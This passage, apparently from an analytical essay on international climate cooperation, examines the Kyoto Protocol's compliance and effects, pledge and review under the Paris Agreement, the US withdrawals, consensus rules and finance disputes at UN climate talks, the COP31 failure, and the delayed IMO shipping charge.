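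The United States was then the largest emitter, producing almost 20% of the world's greenhouse gases according to Bush's *Press Release on Global Climate Change* (2001). It still benefited from other countries' cuts, and the protocol imposed no penalty for staying out. Barrett had pointed out in 1998 that Kyoto lacked any such deterrent, whereas the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members.

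The refusal fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the United States wanted to free-ride. A government that planned to rely on other countries' emissions cuts would demand that they go first, but so would one that was willing to cut if its rivals did. The Senate vote is consistent with either motive, and American domestic politics could also explain the refusal.

Kyoto could take effect only once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, the others could not reach 55% unless Russia joined. Like a member in Barrett's model, Russia could therefore block the treaty by refusing to join. It ratified, and the protocol took effect in 2005.

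But the 55% rule applied only to the protocol's entry into force. After that, a country could leave without bringing the treaty down, so this reason to stay disappeared. Canada found its target costly to meet and withdrew in 2011. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, but Canada avoided this by leaving. As Barrett's model would suggest, a penalty for missing a target has little force when countries can withdraw without penalty.

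### Why every remaining country complied

Shishlov and colleagues checked the final emissions data and allowance trades for 2008–2012. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, only nine emitted more than their limits: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was around 1% of the average yearly emissions that Kyoto capped. The nine bought allowances and credits to cover it, so all 36 countries complied.

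As a group, the countries beat their target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. Most of that margin came from allowances that Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries never needed. Kyoto set their limits relative to emissions from before their economies collapsed, and allowed Russia and Ukraine to emit as much as they had in 1990. Their emissions had already fallen far below that level, mostly for reasons unrelated to climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues estimate this surplus, known as "hot air", at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Rules for counting forests and other land use added another 0.4 billion to the margin.

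They estimate that full participation by the United States and Canada would have reduced the margin by about 1 billion tonnes a year, and they stress that none of these factors alone would have made the group miss its target. The factors combined would have done so. Without the surplus, the margin falls to 0.2 billion tonnes, and including the United States and Canada as well turns it into a shortfall of 0.8 billion, if the effects simply add up.

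Kyoto had the perfect compliance that Barrett assumed, but this didn't make it a strong treaty. That compliance also fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that governments comply because they have promised little. The two explanations are compatible here, since the countries for which the treaty would have been most demanding stayed out or left, and it required nothing of several that remained.

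The number of governments that independently accepted a costly target was well below the protocol's 36 members, though probably still above the three that the theory predicts. Russia and Ukraine gave up nothing by joining, and they gained allowances that they could sell. Members of the European Union can't easily stay out of a treaty that the rest of the union joins, as Harstad notes, so their signatures weren't the separate decisions that the model assumes.

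### How much Kyoto cut emissions

Emissions in the 37 countries with targets fell by 22%, far more than the 5% required, according to the UN climate secretariat figure cited in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026). Because the collapse of the communist economies also reduced emissions, the figure is weak evidence of the protocol's effect. Measuring that effect requires comparing these countries' emissions with what they would have been without Kyoto, which researchers can only estimate.

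Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, estimated what emissions would have been without the protocol, using a method called generalized synthetic control. She uses Germany as an example in Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*. She takes several countries that had no Kyoto commitment but resemble Germany in national income, industry and population, and combines them into a weighted average that represents Germany without the protocol. She found that emissions across the industrialised countries that ratified were about 7% lower than they would otherwise have been.

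Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, used a related method on the major emitters with binding targets and found very little evidence of any reduction in emissions. Maamoun attributes such results to studying countries one at a time, when the protocol worked on them as a group. Averaging over many countries can reveal an effect too small to see in any one of them, but it can also pick up other things the countries had in common, such as European policies that governments might have adopted without the protocol.

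One of those policies was the carbon market that the European Union opened in 2005, in which power stations and factories must hold a permit for each tonne they emit. *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) estimates that the market reduced CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8%, between 2008 and 2016. That is almost half of the cut that EU governments had promised under Kyoto. So at least some of the reduction came from a real policy, although nobody knows whether Europe would have built the market without the treaty.

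A country can also lower its own emissions by importing more of what it uses. Suppose it emits 100 tonnes at home and its net imports account for another 20 tonnes abroad. Its carbon footprint, the emissions caused by everything its people consume or invest in, is 120 tonnes. If it closes a steelworks and buys the steel from China, it may emit only 93 tonnes at home while its net imports account for 27. Its official emissions have fallen by 7%, but its footprint and global emissions are unchanged. This movement of emissions from countries with climate rules to countries without them is called carbon leakage.

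Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, found that countries with Kyoto commitments cut their domestic emissions by about 7% on average, but their carbon footprints didn't fall. Their imported emissions, measured as a share of domestic ones, rose by about 14 percentage points. Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that Kyoto had "at best no effect" on world emissions.

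In their 2011 working paper, which put the rise at 17 points, Aichele and Felbermayr traced the emissions in traded goods for 40 countries that produce over 80% of the world's carbon dioxide. They then compared the change between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007 in countries with Kyoto commitments against the change in countries without them.

Governments that were already planning to cut emissions may have been more willing to ratify, which would make Kyoto look more effective than it was. To deal with this, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto commitments. Members were more likely to take them on, and joining a court that tries war crimes shouldn't itself affect emissions. The method works only if court membership is connected with changes in emissions only through Kyoto commitments, which is plausible but impossible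 to prove.

I would be more worried about the dates.

The data end in 2007, a year before the targets took effect, so the study measures only what governments did in anticipation. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most of these countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports then boomed. The comparison removes the effect of that boom only if the boom raised imports equally in both groups of countries. In a separate study of trade between pairs of countries, Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto commitments raised the carbon in imports from uncommitted countries by around 8%, which supports the case for leakage.

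Maamoun's 7% and theirs are compatible, because hers doesn't count what happened to imports. Leakage could also inflate her estimate. If factories moved to countries without targets, emissions there rose, and she used those countries to estimate what would have happened without Kyoto.

The newest estimate is that ratifying Kyoto lowered carbon dioxide emissions by about 9%. Nguyen and colleagues based it on data from 197 countries between 1990 and 2020, and accounted for countries ratifying in different years. But the estimate covers every country that ratified, including those without a target, such as China, so it can't show what binding limits achieved.

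Kyoto probably lowered emissions in the countries with targets by several percent, but trade offset some, perhaps all, of that reduction. Either way, the effect was small compared with the growth in emissions elsewhere. World emissions from burning fuel rose by about a third between 1995 and 2007.

### The second round

In Doha in 2012, governments amended the protocol to add a second set of targets for 2013–2020, with an average cut of 18% from 1990 levels. The United States remained outside the protocol, and Japan and Russia took on no new targets. Nguyen and colleagues found no clear effect on emissions. The amendment needed so many ratifications that it took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. By then nearly every country had joined the Paris Agreement, which let each government set its own target.

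## Voluntary national pledges: from Copenhagen to the Paris Agreement

Governments turned to self-chosen targets after they failed to agree on binding ones at the Copenhagen summit of 2009. They had met to settle what would follow Kyoto's first round of targets, due to end in 2012, but still disagreed about limits for developing countries. In the last hours a small group of leaders drafted a short accord, which the full conference took note of but did not adopt. The accord set a warming limit of 2°C and invited each country to submit its own target.

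The targets that countries submitted fell far short of that limit, as Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) recount in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. Governments then started negotiating a new agreement but still let each country set its own target. Most had already submitted their pledges when they met in Paris in 2015 to finish the treaty, whose main novelty was a procedure for reviewing the pledges. Under this system, which negotiators call pledge and review, countries report on their targets but face no penalty for missing them.

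### What the Paris Agreement makes compulsory

The Paris Agreement is binding under international law, but what it binds countries to do is mostly paperwork. The wording of the treaty, in the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, shows where the duties stop:

| What a country might do | Wording | Is it a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a pledge every five years | "shall" | Yes |
| Report its emissions and its progress | "shall" | Yes |
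| Adopt policies aimed at meeting the pledge | "shall pursue" | Yes, but they don't have to work |
| Make each pledge stronger than the last | "will represent a progression" | An expectation, with no test of what counts |
| Meet the pledge | "intends to achieve" | No |

A country that pledges to cut its emissions by 30% and manages only 5% has still complied with the Paris Agreement if it submitted the pledge, adopted policies meant to achieve it and reported the result. A country would be in breach if it never reported its emissions, even if it had cut them by 40%. But it would face no penalty, because the committee that oversees compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

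Technical experts check each country's reports, and governments then consider one another's progress in a joint session. Every five years, governments carry out a global stocktake, which assesses the world's collective progress towards the treaty's goals. The first was in 2023, and the next is due in 2028. Governments are meant to use the results when they write their next pledges. But the stocktake doesn't assess countries individually, so governments can agree that the pledges add up to too little without saying whose pledge is too small.

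### Why nearly every country joined

The Paris Agreement took effect less than eleven months after governments adopted it, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years. The Paris Agreement now has 194 parties, including the European Union, and only the United States has ever left.

The Paris Agreement's design removed the main objections to Kyoto. Every member must submit a pledge, which addressed the US Senate's 1997 complaint that developing countries were exempt. Each government writes its own pledge, so India could promise to cut emissions relative to the size of its economy while its total emissions kept growing. Because the targets weren't binding, American officials treated Paris as an executive agreement, which a president can join without a Senate vote. Barack Obama did so in September 2016.

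In Barrett's model, countries stay out of a treaty because it would require cuts that cost them more than they gain. Under the Paris Agreement, a country that doesn't want to cut emissions can join and pledge very little. The incentive to free-ride is as strong as before, but it now affects how much countries pledge instead of whether they join.

### Whether the pledges have risen

Countries were supposed to submit new pledges, with targets for 2035, by February 2025, according to *Key Negotiations & Related Outcomes of the UN Climate Conference in Belém* (2026) by C2ES, an American climate policy institute. Submitting a pledge is one of the few things the Paris Agreement requires, but most governments were late. By September 2025, only 60 countries, producing 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced a 2035 target, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). Another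 11 plans reached the UN's registry between 30 September and 4 November, as IISD, a sustainable development institute, reported. A year later, every member of the G20 group of large economies had submitted a 2035 target except Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States, which had dropped the target Joe Biden's government submitted in 2024.

Many of the new targets require governments to do little or nothing new. China promised to cut its emissions by at least 7% by 2035, which analysts expect it to achieve easily, and the pledges from Russia and Türkiye appear weaker than those countries' existing policies (*UN warns world failing to curb global warming*, The Nation, Thailand, 2025). UNEP calculated in 2025 that new pledges across the G20 would bring emissions only 2.8 billion tonnes below the level expected under current policies.

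Governments may also strengthen an existing pledge at any time. By October 2026, Mexico was the only G20 country whose latest plan raised its target for 2030, the Mail & Guardian reported.

UNEP's warming projection based on pledges improved by about 0.3°C in 2025, but after allowing for the change in method and the American withdrawal, only about 0.1°C is left for the rest of the world's new pledges. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that analyses the policies of 40 countries, raised its projection based on pledges and targets from 2.1°C to 2.2°C in 2025, mainly because of the United States, and found "little to no measurable progress" for the fourth year in a row, according to Common Dreams' *'Little to No Measurable Progress' on Climate*.

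The pledges have risen since 2015, but much too slowly. Governments have promised to cut emissions by 11 to 15% by 2035, but a 45% cut is needed. The promised cuts come to roughly 6 to 9 billion tonnes a year, out of the 26 billion needed.

Most large countries are also not on course to meet their pledges. Under current policies, only six G20 members are likely to meet their 2030 targets without outside help: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The list reflects how demanding the targets are more than how much effort each country is making, since India can meet its target while its total emissions rise. As under Kyoto, a country can comply fully without cutting its emissions much.

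An example shows why removing the American pledge made the gap between promises and policies appear to shrink in UNEP's 2026 figures. Suppose two countries each promise to cut their emissions to 60 tonnes, but their policies will bring one down to 70 and the other only to 95. The gap is 45 tonnes. If the second country leaves the agreement, analysts replace its pledge with the 95 tonnes it is heading for, and the gap shrinks to 10, even though neither country's expected emissions have changed. The total expected if all pledges are met rises from 120 tonnes to 155, which is why the same withdrawal made UNEP's projection based on pledges worse.

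### Does review make countries do more?

The Paris Agreement relies on governments caring what others think of their pledges and progress. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea with 195 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of five. Each student had five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep or contribute them. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero only if the group contributed all 100.

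As in their earlier experiment with an uncertain threshold, this made the game a prisoner's dilemma. Each red chip contributed beyond the fiftieth brought the group €2.25 in total, but it cost the student who contributed it €1 and returned only 45 cents to that student.

The students first proposed targets for the group, and the middle proposal became the target. They then pledged individual contributions. After that, they contributed in two stages and saw everyone's choices after each stage. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do, and saw the average grade each player received. The grades did not affect anyone's money. Depending on the version, students gave them after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

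In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target, and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Review mainly raised targets and pledges. Students who knew that grading would come after the pledges or at the end proposed targets about 13 chips higher than students who faced no grading, and higher targets led to somewhat higher pledges.

Grading affected contributions much less. Grading after the pledges or halfway through made no clear difference. Groups graded at the end contributed 19% more than ungraded groups, about 69 chips per group instead of 58, which lowered the risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. This effect would be useful if real, but a difference this large would appear about one time in nine even if grading did nothing.

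The groups that did well had members who contributed early. In the 11 groups (out of 39) that contributed at least 75 chips, only one student gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six worst groups averaged more than one such student each, and their other members responded by giving less in the second stage. Some students who pledged a lot contributed very little, so high pledges alone did not guarantee that a group would do well.

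*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the structure of Paris. The 371 participants, recruited at the National University of Singapore, played in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, each participant chose to produce between 0 and 40 units. Producing more earned them more money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round. The best level for the group was 19.2 units each, while purely self-interested players would produce 25.8.

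After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make agreements. Members pledged limits on their own production, voted on the whole set of pledges and then each decided whether to join. In some versions, members who exceeded their pledges paid a fine. In others, players ranked one another each round, and the organisers had a tree planted in the name of the player with the best reputation.

| Version | Average production | Joined | Pledged less than they had produced before | Kept their pledge |
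|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and ranking | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, ranking and fines | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

Most participants joined and kept their pledges, but production didn't fall in any version. In the version with pledges alone, the average pledge was a limit of 25.4 units, more than participants produced with no agreement. Fines increased compliance but didn't reduce production, since anyone who expected to pay one could pledge a higher limit or not join.

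The resemblance to the real pledges is close, but neither experiment can show how governments behave. The opinions of voters, journalists and campaigners may matter more to ministers than a stranger's grade matters to a student. On the other hand, the students could see exactly what everyone had contributed. Governments write their pledges in different terms, such as total emissions, emissions per unit of output, or cuts relative to a forecast, which makes it hard to tell whether two similar countries have promised similar efforts. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review does harm, and recommended adding stronger measures to it instead of abandoning it.

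### The American exits

The United States has tested what happens when a large member leaves. These are the dates in the official records:

| Step | Formal notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Joined Paris | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Left Paris | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Rejoined Paris | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Left Paris again | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
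| Is leaving the UNFCCC | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

Donald Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but a country can't give notice until the agreement has been in force there for three years, and withdrawal then takes another year. The United Nations (2019) confirmed that it received the US notice on the first day allowed. The withdrawal took effect the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost. Biden (2021) signed *Acceptance on Behalf of the United States of America* on his first day in office, and the US rejoined thirty days later, according to a treaty record kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

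The second US exit was quicker. The three-year waiting period had already passed by January 2025, so only the one-year notice period applied, according to the United Nations depositary notice, *United States of America* (2025).

In January 2026 the White House announced that it would also leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UNFCCC (AFP's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening global pullback* (2026)). The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates the formal notice to 27 February 2026, so the country remains a member of the convention until 27 February 2027. Its duty to report emissions under the convention, which continued after it left the Paris Agreement, will then end.

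Leaving the UNFCCC also makes it harder for the United States to return to the Paris Agreement. Only members of the convention can join the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether that approval would still be enough. Even a quick return might not restore much trust, since other governments have now seen an American pledge lapse twice after a change of president.

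UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the second US withdrawal from Paris would add about 0.1°C of warming. UNEP's 2026 projection worsened by roughly that amount, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), but revisions to past emissions figures also contributed, so 0.1°C is only a rough guide to the withdrawal's effect.

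The figure reflects no longer counting the American pledge to cut emissions by at least 61% from 2005 levels by 2035, so it would also be a mistake to read it as the effect of giving up membership. Current American policies would have raised emissions whether or not the country had left. The United States was still a member of the Paris Agreement throughout 2025, and its emissions rose that year by 133 million tonnes, 70% of the combined increase in the 124 countries where emissions went up.

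### How much credit Paris deserves

Supporters of the agreement argue that it influences governments by changing what they expect of one another. The treaty calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and national net-zero targets apply that aim to individual countries. Britain wrote a 2050 target into law in 2019, and the European Union did the same in 2021. Meeting all the net-zero targets would lower UNEP's warming projection by another 0.5°C, several times as much as the 2025 round of pledges did, but most of the promised cuts are decades away.

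Projected warming has also fallen. Before Paris, the world was heading for about 4°C, according to The Independent's *UN report*, compared with 2.8°C under current policies today. That is a bigger fall than the one measured from UNEP's 2015 projection, but both include the effects of everything that has happened since Paris, such as cheaper solar panels, and not just of the agreement itself.

Some of the improvement comes from government policy. UNEP's 2026 edition reviewed more than 220 evaluations and found that policies for the electricity sector cut its emissions by an average of 9% compared with having no such policies. Carbon taxes and emissions trading cut emissions by 5 to 13%. These results show that policies work, but not how many of those policies governments would have adopted without the Paris Agreement.

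The effect of technology is even harder to separate from that of the treaty. Since 2015, renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as in UNEP's scenarios from that year, and solar capacity seven times as fast. Falling costs are a more likely explanation for growth so far beyond expectations than the modest pledges of 2015. Paris could plausibly have helped lower those costs by convincing manufacturers that demand would last, which would justify bigger factories and make production cheaper, but solar panels had already been getting cheaper for decades before the treaty.

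Researchers can trace the effect of the pledges to Paris more directly than any other effect, and for the 2025 round it looks small. The agreement's influence on norms and investment could be considerably larger, but researchers can't tell from the data whether a country passed a climate law because of Paris or joined Paris because it already wanted the law. The second explanation fits the United States better, since both its climate policy and its membership changed when a new president took office.

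## Decisions by consensus and the dispute over who pays

Each government writes its own pledge under the Paris Agreement, but governments still make joint decisions at the yearly conferences, such as what the global stocktake concludes and how much money rich countries should provide. Nearly 200 governments have to agree on each decision, and a single objection can be enough to block it.

### How one country can block a decision

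In *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (2024), Joanna Depledge, who used to work for the UN climate secretariat, traces the problem to the months before COP1 in 1995. The secretariat had drafted routine rules of procedure modelled on those of other treaties. Draft rule 42 told countries to seek consensus but allowed a two-thirds majority to decide as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other members of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, objected because they wanted to be able to block any strong new treaty. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests advised them and passed notes to their delegates so openly that the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor.

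Rich countries also wanted a veto, in their case over financial decisions. The United States and France insisted that these be made by consensus, while developing countries, which had enough votes to win, wanted them put to a vote. UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) sets out the two competing versions of the rule. The first allows voting as a last resort, with possible exceptions for new protocols and finance. The second requires consensus on all substantive matters except finance, which a two-thirds majority could decide. That version would have let oil producers block decisions on emissions without letting donors block decisions about their own money.

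The convention requires countries to adopt these rules by consensus, so they could not settle their disagreement over voting by a vote. Every COP since 1995 has applied the draft rules without rule 42, which leaves consensus as the default. Most UN bodies, including the General Assembly and the Security Council, allow voting in at least some circumstances, according to Mother Jones' *One rule is dooming the UN climate talks* (2025).

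The one way around the deadlock is to amend the convention itself, which takes a three-quarters majority. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed doing this to add a voting rule. They never won enough support, partly because each government would have had to ratify the amendment, which could have left some countries under the new rule and others under the old one. National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* quotes Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations at COP31, complaining afterwards that "you also need consensus to change consensus", which is true of the rules of procedure but not of the convention.

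Countries in the climate talks have never defined consensus, either. It usually means that no country states an objection, but the chair decides which objections to hear. Six countries stopped the Copenhagen conference from adopting its accord in 2009. A year later in Cancún, Bolivia objected alone and the chair overruled it. The chair in Doha ignored Russia in 2012, and the chair in Paris ignored Nicaragua in 2015. Overruling a country can disrupt later talks, though. Russia retaliated in 2013 by demanding a review of how countries make decisions under the convention, and the dispute blocked the work of one of the convention's permanent bodies for a whole session.

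Two-thirds voting lets supporters of a decision ignore the most reluctant third of countries, while consensus requires them to win over even the most reluctant one. On fossil fuels, this is likely to be a country that depends on selling them. Such a country loses little by blocking a decision, since its oil exports continue as before if the talks fail. Depledge concludes that small groups of objectors have weakened, postponed or blocked countless decisions, although governments still adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement by consensus.

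### The dispute over responsibility

Countries that gain from emissions cuts could in principle pay those that would lose by making them to agree. In the earlier example of ten equal countries, one that makes the $50 cut loses $30, while the other nine together gain $180, six times what they would need to compensate it. But each of the nine would prefer the other eight to pay, so the free-rider problem recurs in the dispute over who pays.

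The 1992 convention gave governments a principle for dividing that bill, "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under this principle, all countries share the duty to protect the climate, but those that caused more of the problem and have more money should do more. The convention listed the developed countries, which were to take the lead in cutting emissions, and separately listed the richest of them, which had to help pay for developing countries' efforts. China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia were not on the second list and still aren't, although all three have grown much richer.

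How much each country owes depends heavily on whether one counts past or present emissions. The United States has produced about a quarter of the fossil CO2 emitted since 1850 but now produces only about an eighth of the world's emissions. China has produced roughly 15% of the historical total and now produces 32% of the world's emissions. If countries divided a yearly bill of $300 billion by historical emissions, the United States would owe about $75 billion and China $45 billion. If they divided it by current emissions, the American share would fall to about $38 billion and the Chinese share would rise to $96 billion.

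Neither measure is obviously right. Past emissions are still warming the planet, and the countries that produced them grew rich in the process. But they emitted much of that CO2 before anyone knew the danger, and no amount of American or European money will stabilise the climate if today's largest emitter keeps emitting. The Paris Agreement left the question mostly unresolved. Its Article 9 obliges developed countries to provide finance and only encourages others to do so.

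### What rich countries promised and what they delivered

At Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 from public and private sources. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official count, put the total for 2020 at $83 billion. The total first passed $100 billion in 2022, two years late, when it reached $116 billion. Most of the public money came as loans, which the count includes at face value even though borrowers must repay them.

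The next general target came at COP29 in Baku in 2024. According to e-mc2.gr's *'Systematically Failed'*, developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year by 2035 and were promised $300 billion, with the larger figure kept as an aspiration.

Countries hold separate negotiations over money for adaptation, which means protecting against the effects of warming with measures such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops. Private investors are harder to attract for this, because a sea wall earns no revenue. In 2021 governments set a target of doubling adaptation finance to $40 billion a year by 2025. The poorest countries then asked for $120 billion by 2030, and governments at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in 2025 responded with a call to triple adaptation finance by 2035, as OGN reports.

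| Agreed | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $100 billion a year | 2020 | $83 billion in 2020, and over $100 billion from 2022 |
| 2021 | Adaptation finance doubled to $40 billion a year | 2025 | Probably missed |
| 2024 | $300 billion a year | 2035 | Not yet due |
| 2025 | Adaptation finance tripled | 2035 | No agreed starting figure |

The Belém promise to triple adaptation finance did not specify a baseline. Tripling the 2021 target would give $120 billion a year, but actual flows are below that target. In *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025), the head of an Indian renewable energy company puts developing countries' adaptation needs at $310–365 billion a year by 2035, or 12 times current flows. That implies current flows of $26–30 billion, which would triple to about $80–90 billion. The choice of baseline therefore changes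 the promise by $30–40 billion a year, more than all current adaptation finance.

African negotiators went to COP31 asking for a clear baseline and at least $120 billion a year by 2035, according to Daily Maverick's *Longest-ever UN climate talks collapse over fossil fuels and funding* (2026). The European Union's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had already ruled out new financial commitments, as Down To Earth's *It's a shame* (2026) reports. An early draft in Antalya included the $120 billion, but a later draft dropped it.

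### The transition away from fossil fuels, from Dubai to Antalya

For most of the history of the climate talks, governments avoided naming fossil fuels, the main cause of climate change. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, they called on countries for the first time to transition away from fossil fuels as a whole. The phrase was a compromise with governments that wanted a "phase-out", and it set no dates or amounts, but Saudi Arabia did not block it.

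At COP30 two years later, 87 countries wanted to endorse a roadmap for the transition, according to The New Republic's *The U.N. Climate Talks Were a Disaster. But There’s a Silver Lining*. *COP30 decisions*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia refused to accept the roadmap. The final text left it out, and Brazil, which chaired the talks, said it would write a roadmap itself, outside the negotiations.

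COP31 was supposed to end on Friday 20 November 2026. Türkiye, the host, and Australia, which ran the negotiations, had drafted an overarching political text called the Antalya Pact. About 130 countries had backed a letter asking for the pact to include the Dubai commitment, according to IBTimes UK's *'Complete COP-out'*. The first draft called for a faster phase-out, but Daily Maverick reports that the presidency removed this after Saudi Arabia, India and China objected. Instead, the draft set a goal of raising electricity's share of the world's final energy use from about 23% to 35% by 2035. Electric cars and heating can replace oil and gas, but the draft did not require the electricity to come from clean sources. It also promoted carbon capture (trapping CO2 from power stations and factories), which oil producers favour.

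The last version referred only indirectly to the Dubai decision and did not name coal, oil or gas. On Sunday 22 November the EU, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu and Belize refused to accept it. Down To Earth reports that the EU objected to the omission of fossil fuels, the retreat from earlier commitments and the emphasis on carbon capture, which it feared would look like a substitute for cutting emissions. The Marshall Islands' envoy also complained that rich countries had come with "empty hands", according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. The presidency declared that there was no consensus and the text was not adopted, the first such failure since Copenhagen.

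Unusually, governments that wanted stronger language used the veto themselves, because they preferred no text to a weak one. In earlier years, oil producers had used it to keep strong language out, and these governments had accepted the weak text that remained.

The conference itself did not collapse. Peel and Bowen, in *Fossil Taboo*, point out that nothing requires a COP to adopt an overarching text, and that countries have done so regularly only since 2021. The presidency counted 36 other items on which countries agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News. They include:

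- moving the Adaptation Fund, set up under Kyoto, fully under the Paris Agreement
- a task force to improve the indicators that measure countries' preparations for warming
- rules for a programme of talks on climate finance in 2027 and 2028
- three more years of work on a "just transition", meaning help for workers and communities that depend on fossil fuels
- guidance on international carbon markets.

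These five decisions keep the system running, but none commits a country to cutting emissions or adds money. Governments failed to extend their work programme on emissions cuts, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* reports. According to Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*, they also postponed talks to COP32 in Addis Ababa in 2027. Those talks will cover what countries must do once warming passes 1.5°C.

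### Conflicting accounts of the failure

Darragh O'Brien, the Irish minister who spoke for the EU, told the news agency AFP that oil states had "hijacked" the summit. The Saudi negotiator Mohammad Ayoub, speaking for the Arab Group, said that all solutions should be considered and that each country should choose among them.

Unnamed sources in the presidency gave Hürriyet Daily News a different version. They said that Türkiye had offered three compromise texts and that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier COP decisions, but that the EU then raised new objections about trade. The EU charges a carbon price on some imports, which India and other developing countries resent, so it had a reason to be wary of trade language. But the presidency also had a reason to blame someone else. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters reported that Saudi, Chinese and Russian officials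 had easy access to the presidency's offices while other groups struggled to get meetings. Türkiye denied favouring anyone.

The two versions may conflict less than they seem to. If the reference that Saudi Arabia accepted was the final draft's hint at the Dubai decision, Saudi Arabia had agreed to cite the decision but not to restate its contents. Peel and Bowen also write that Saudi Arabia seemed ready to accept the text once it promoted electrification and left out fossil fuels. The EU could then truthfully say that the text did not mention fossil fuels, and the presidency that the EU was the one to refuse it.

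Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, blamed the presidency for poor leadership and developed countries for obstructing progress on finance. The second criticism is relevant to the EU's strategy, which was to seek developing countries' support against the oil producers while offering them no new money. Several of the most vulnerable countries sided with the EU anyway, but others had less reason to.

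### The shipping charge, and threats against cooperation

Talks on shipping show what can happen in a body that allows votes. Ships produce nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, mostly outside any country's borders. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates them, approved draft rules that would set a standard for cleaner fuel and charge ships for emissions above a limit. The charge would have been the first worldwide carbon charge on any industry. Sixty-three states supported the draft, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025).

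The United States set out to stop the final vote, due that October. In August, four cabinet members called the plan a global carbon tax on Americans and warned other governments that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. The United States later threatened tariffs, port fees, sanctions and visa restrictions. At the October meeting, Singapore moved to postpone the decision for a year and Saudi Arabia put the motion to a vote. It passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO's MEPC Meeting Votes to Delay Adoption of Net-Zero Framework*.

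In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the plan, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers argued that any rules needed consensus, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At a meeting that ended on 1 May, 55 countries supported the plan and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, by the count in IFSMA's *Progress with Net Zero Framework*. On 4 December governments put off the decision again, extending the original one-year delay, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. Saudi Arabia now proposes that shipowners invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying a charge.

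The talks resume on 31 March 2027. Delegates have moved towards a common outline but have not agreed on any charge, how fast fuel must become cleaner, or who would control the money, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Lloyd’s Register* (2026). Ships would have to meet the fuel standard from 2030 at the earliest.

Economists who study treaties often propose trade penalties to deter free-riders, but the United States used them to deter cooperation. A government that expected a modest benefit from cleaner shipping could lose far more from American tariffs, so it had reason to vote for delay whatever it thought of the charge. Trade penalties help whichever side has the larger market and is willing to use them, including a side that opposes climate action.

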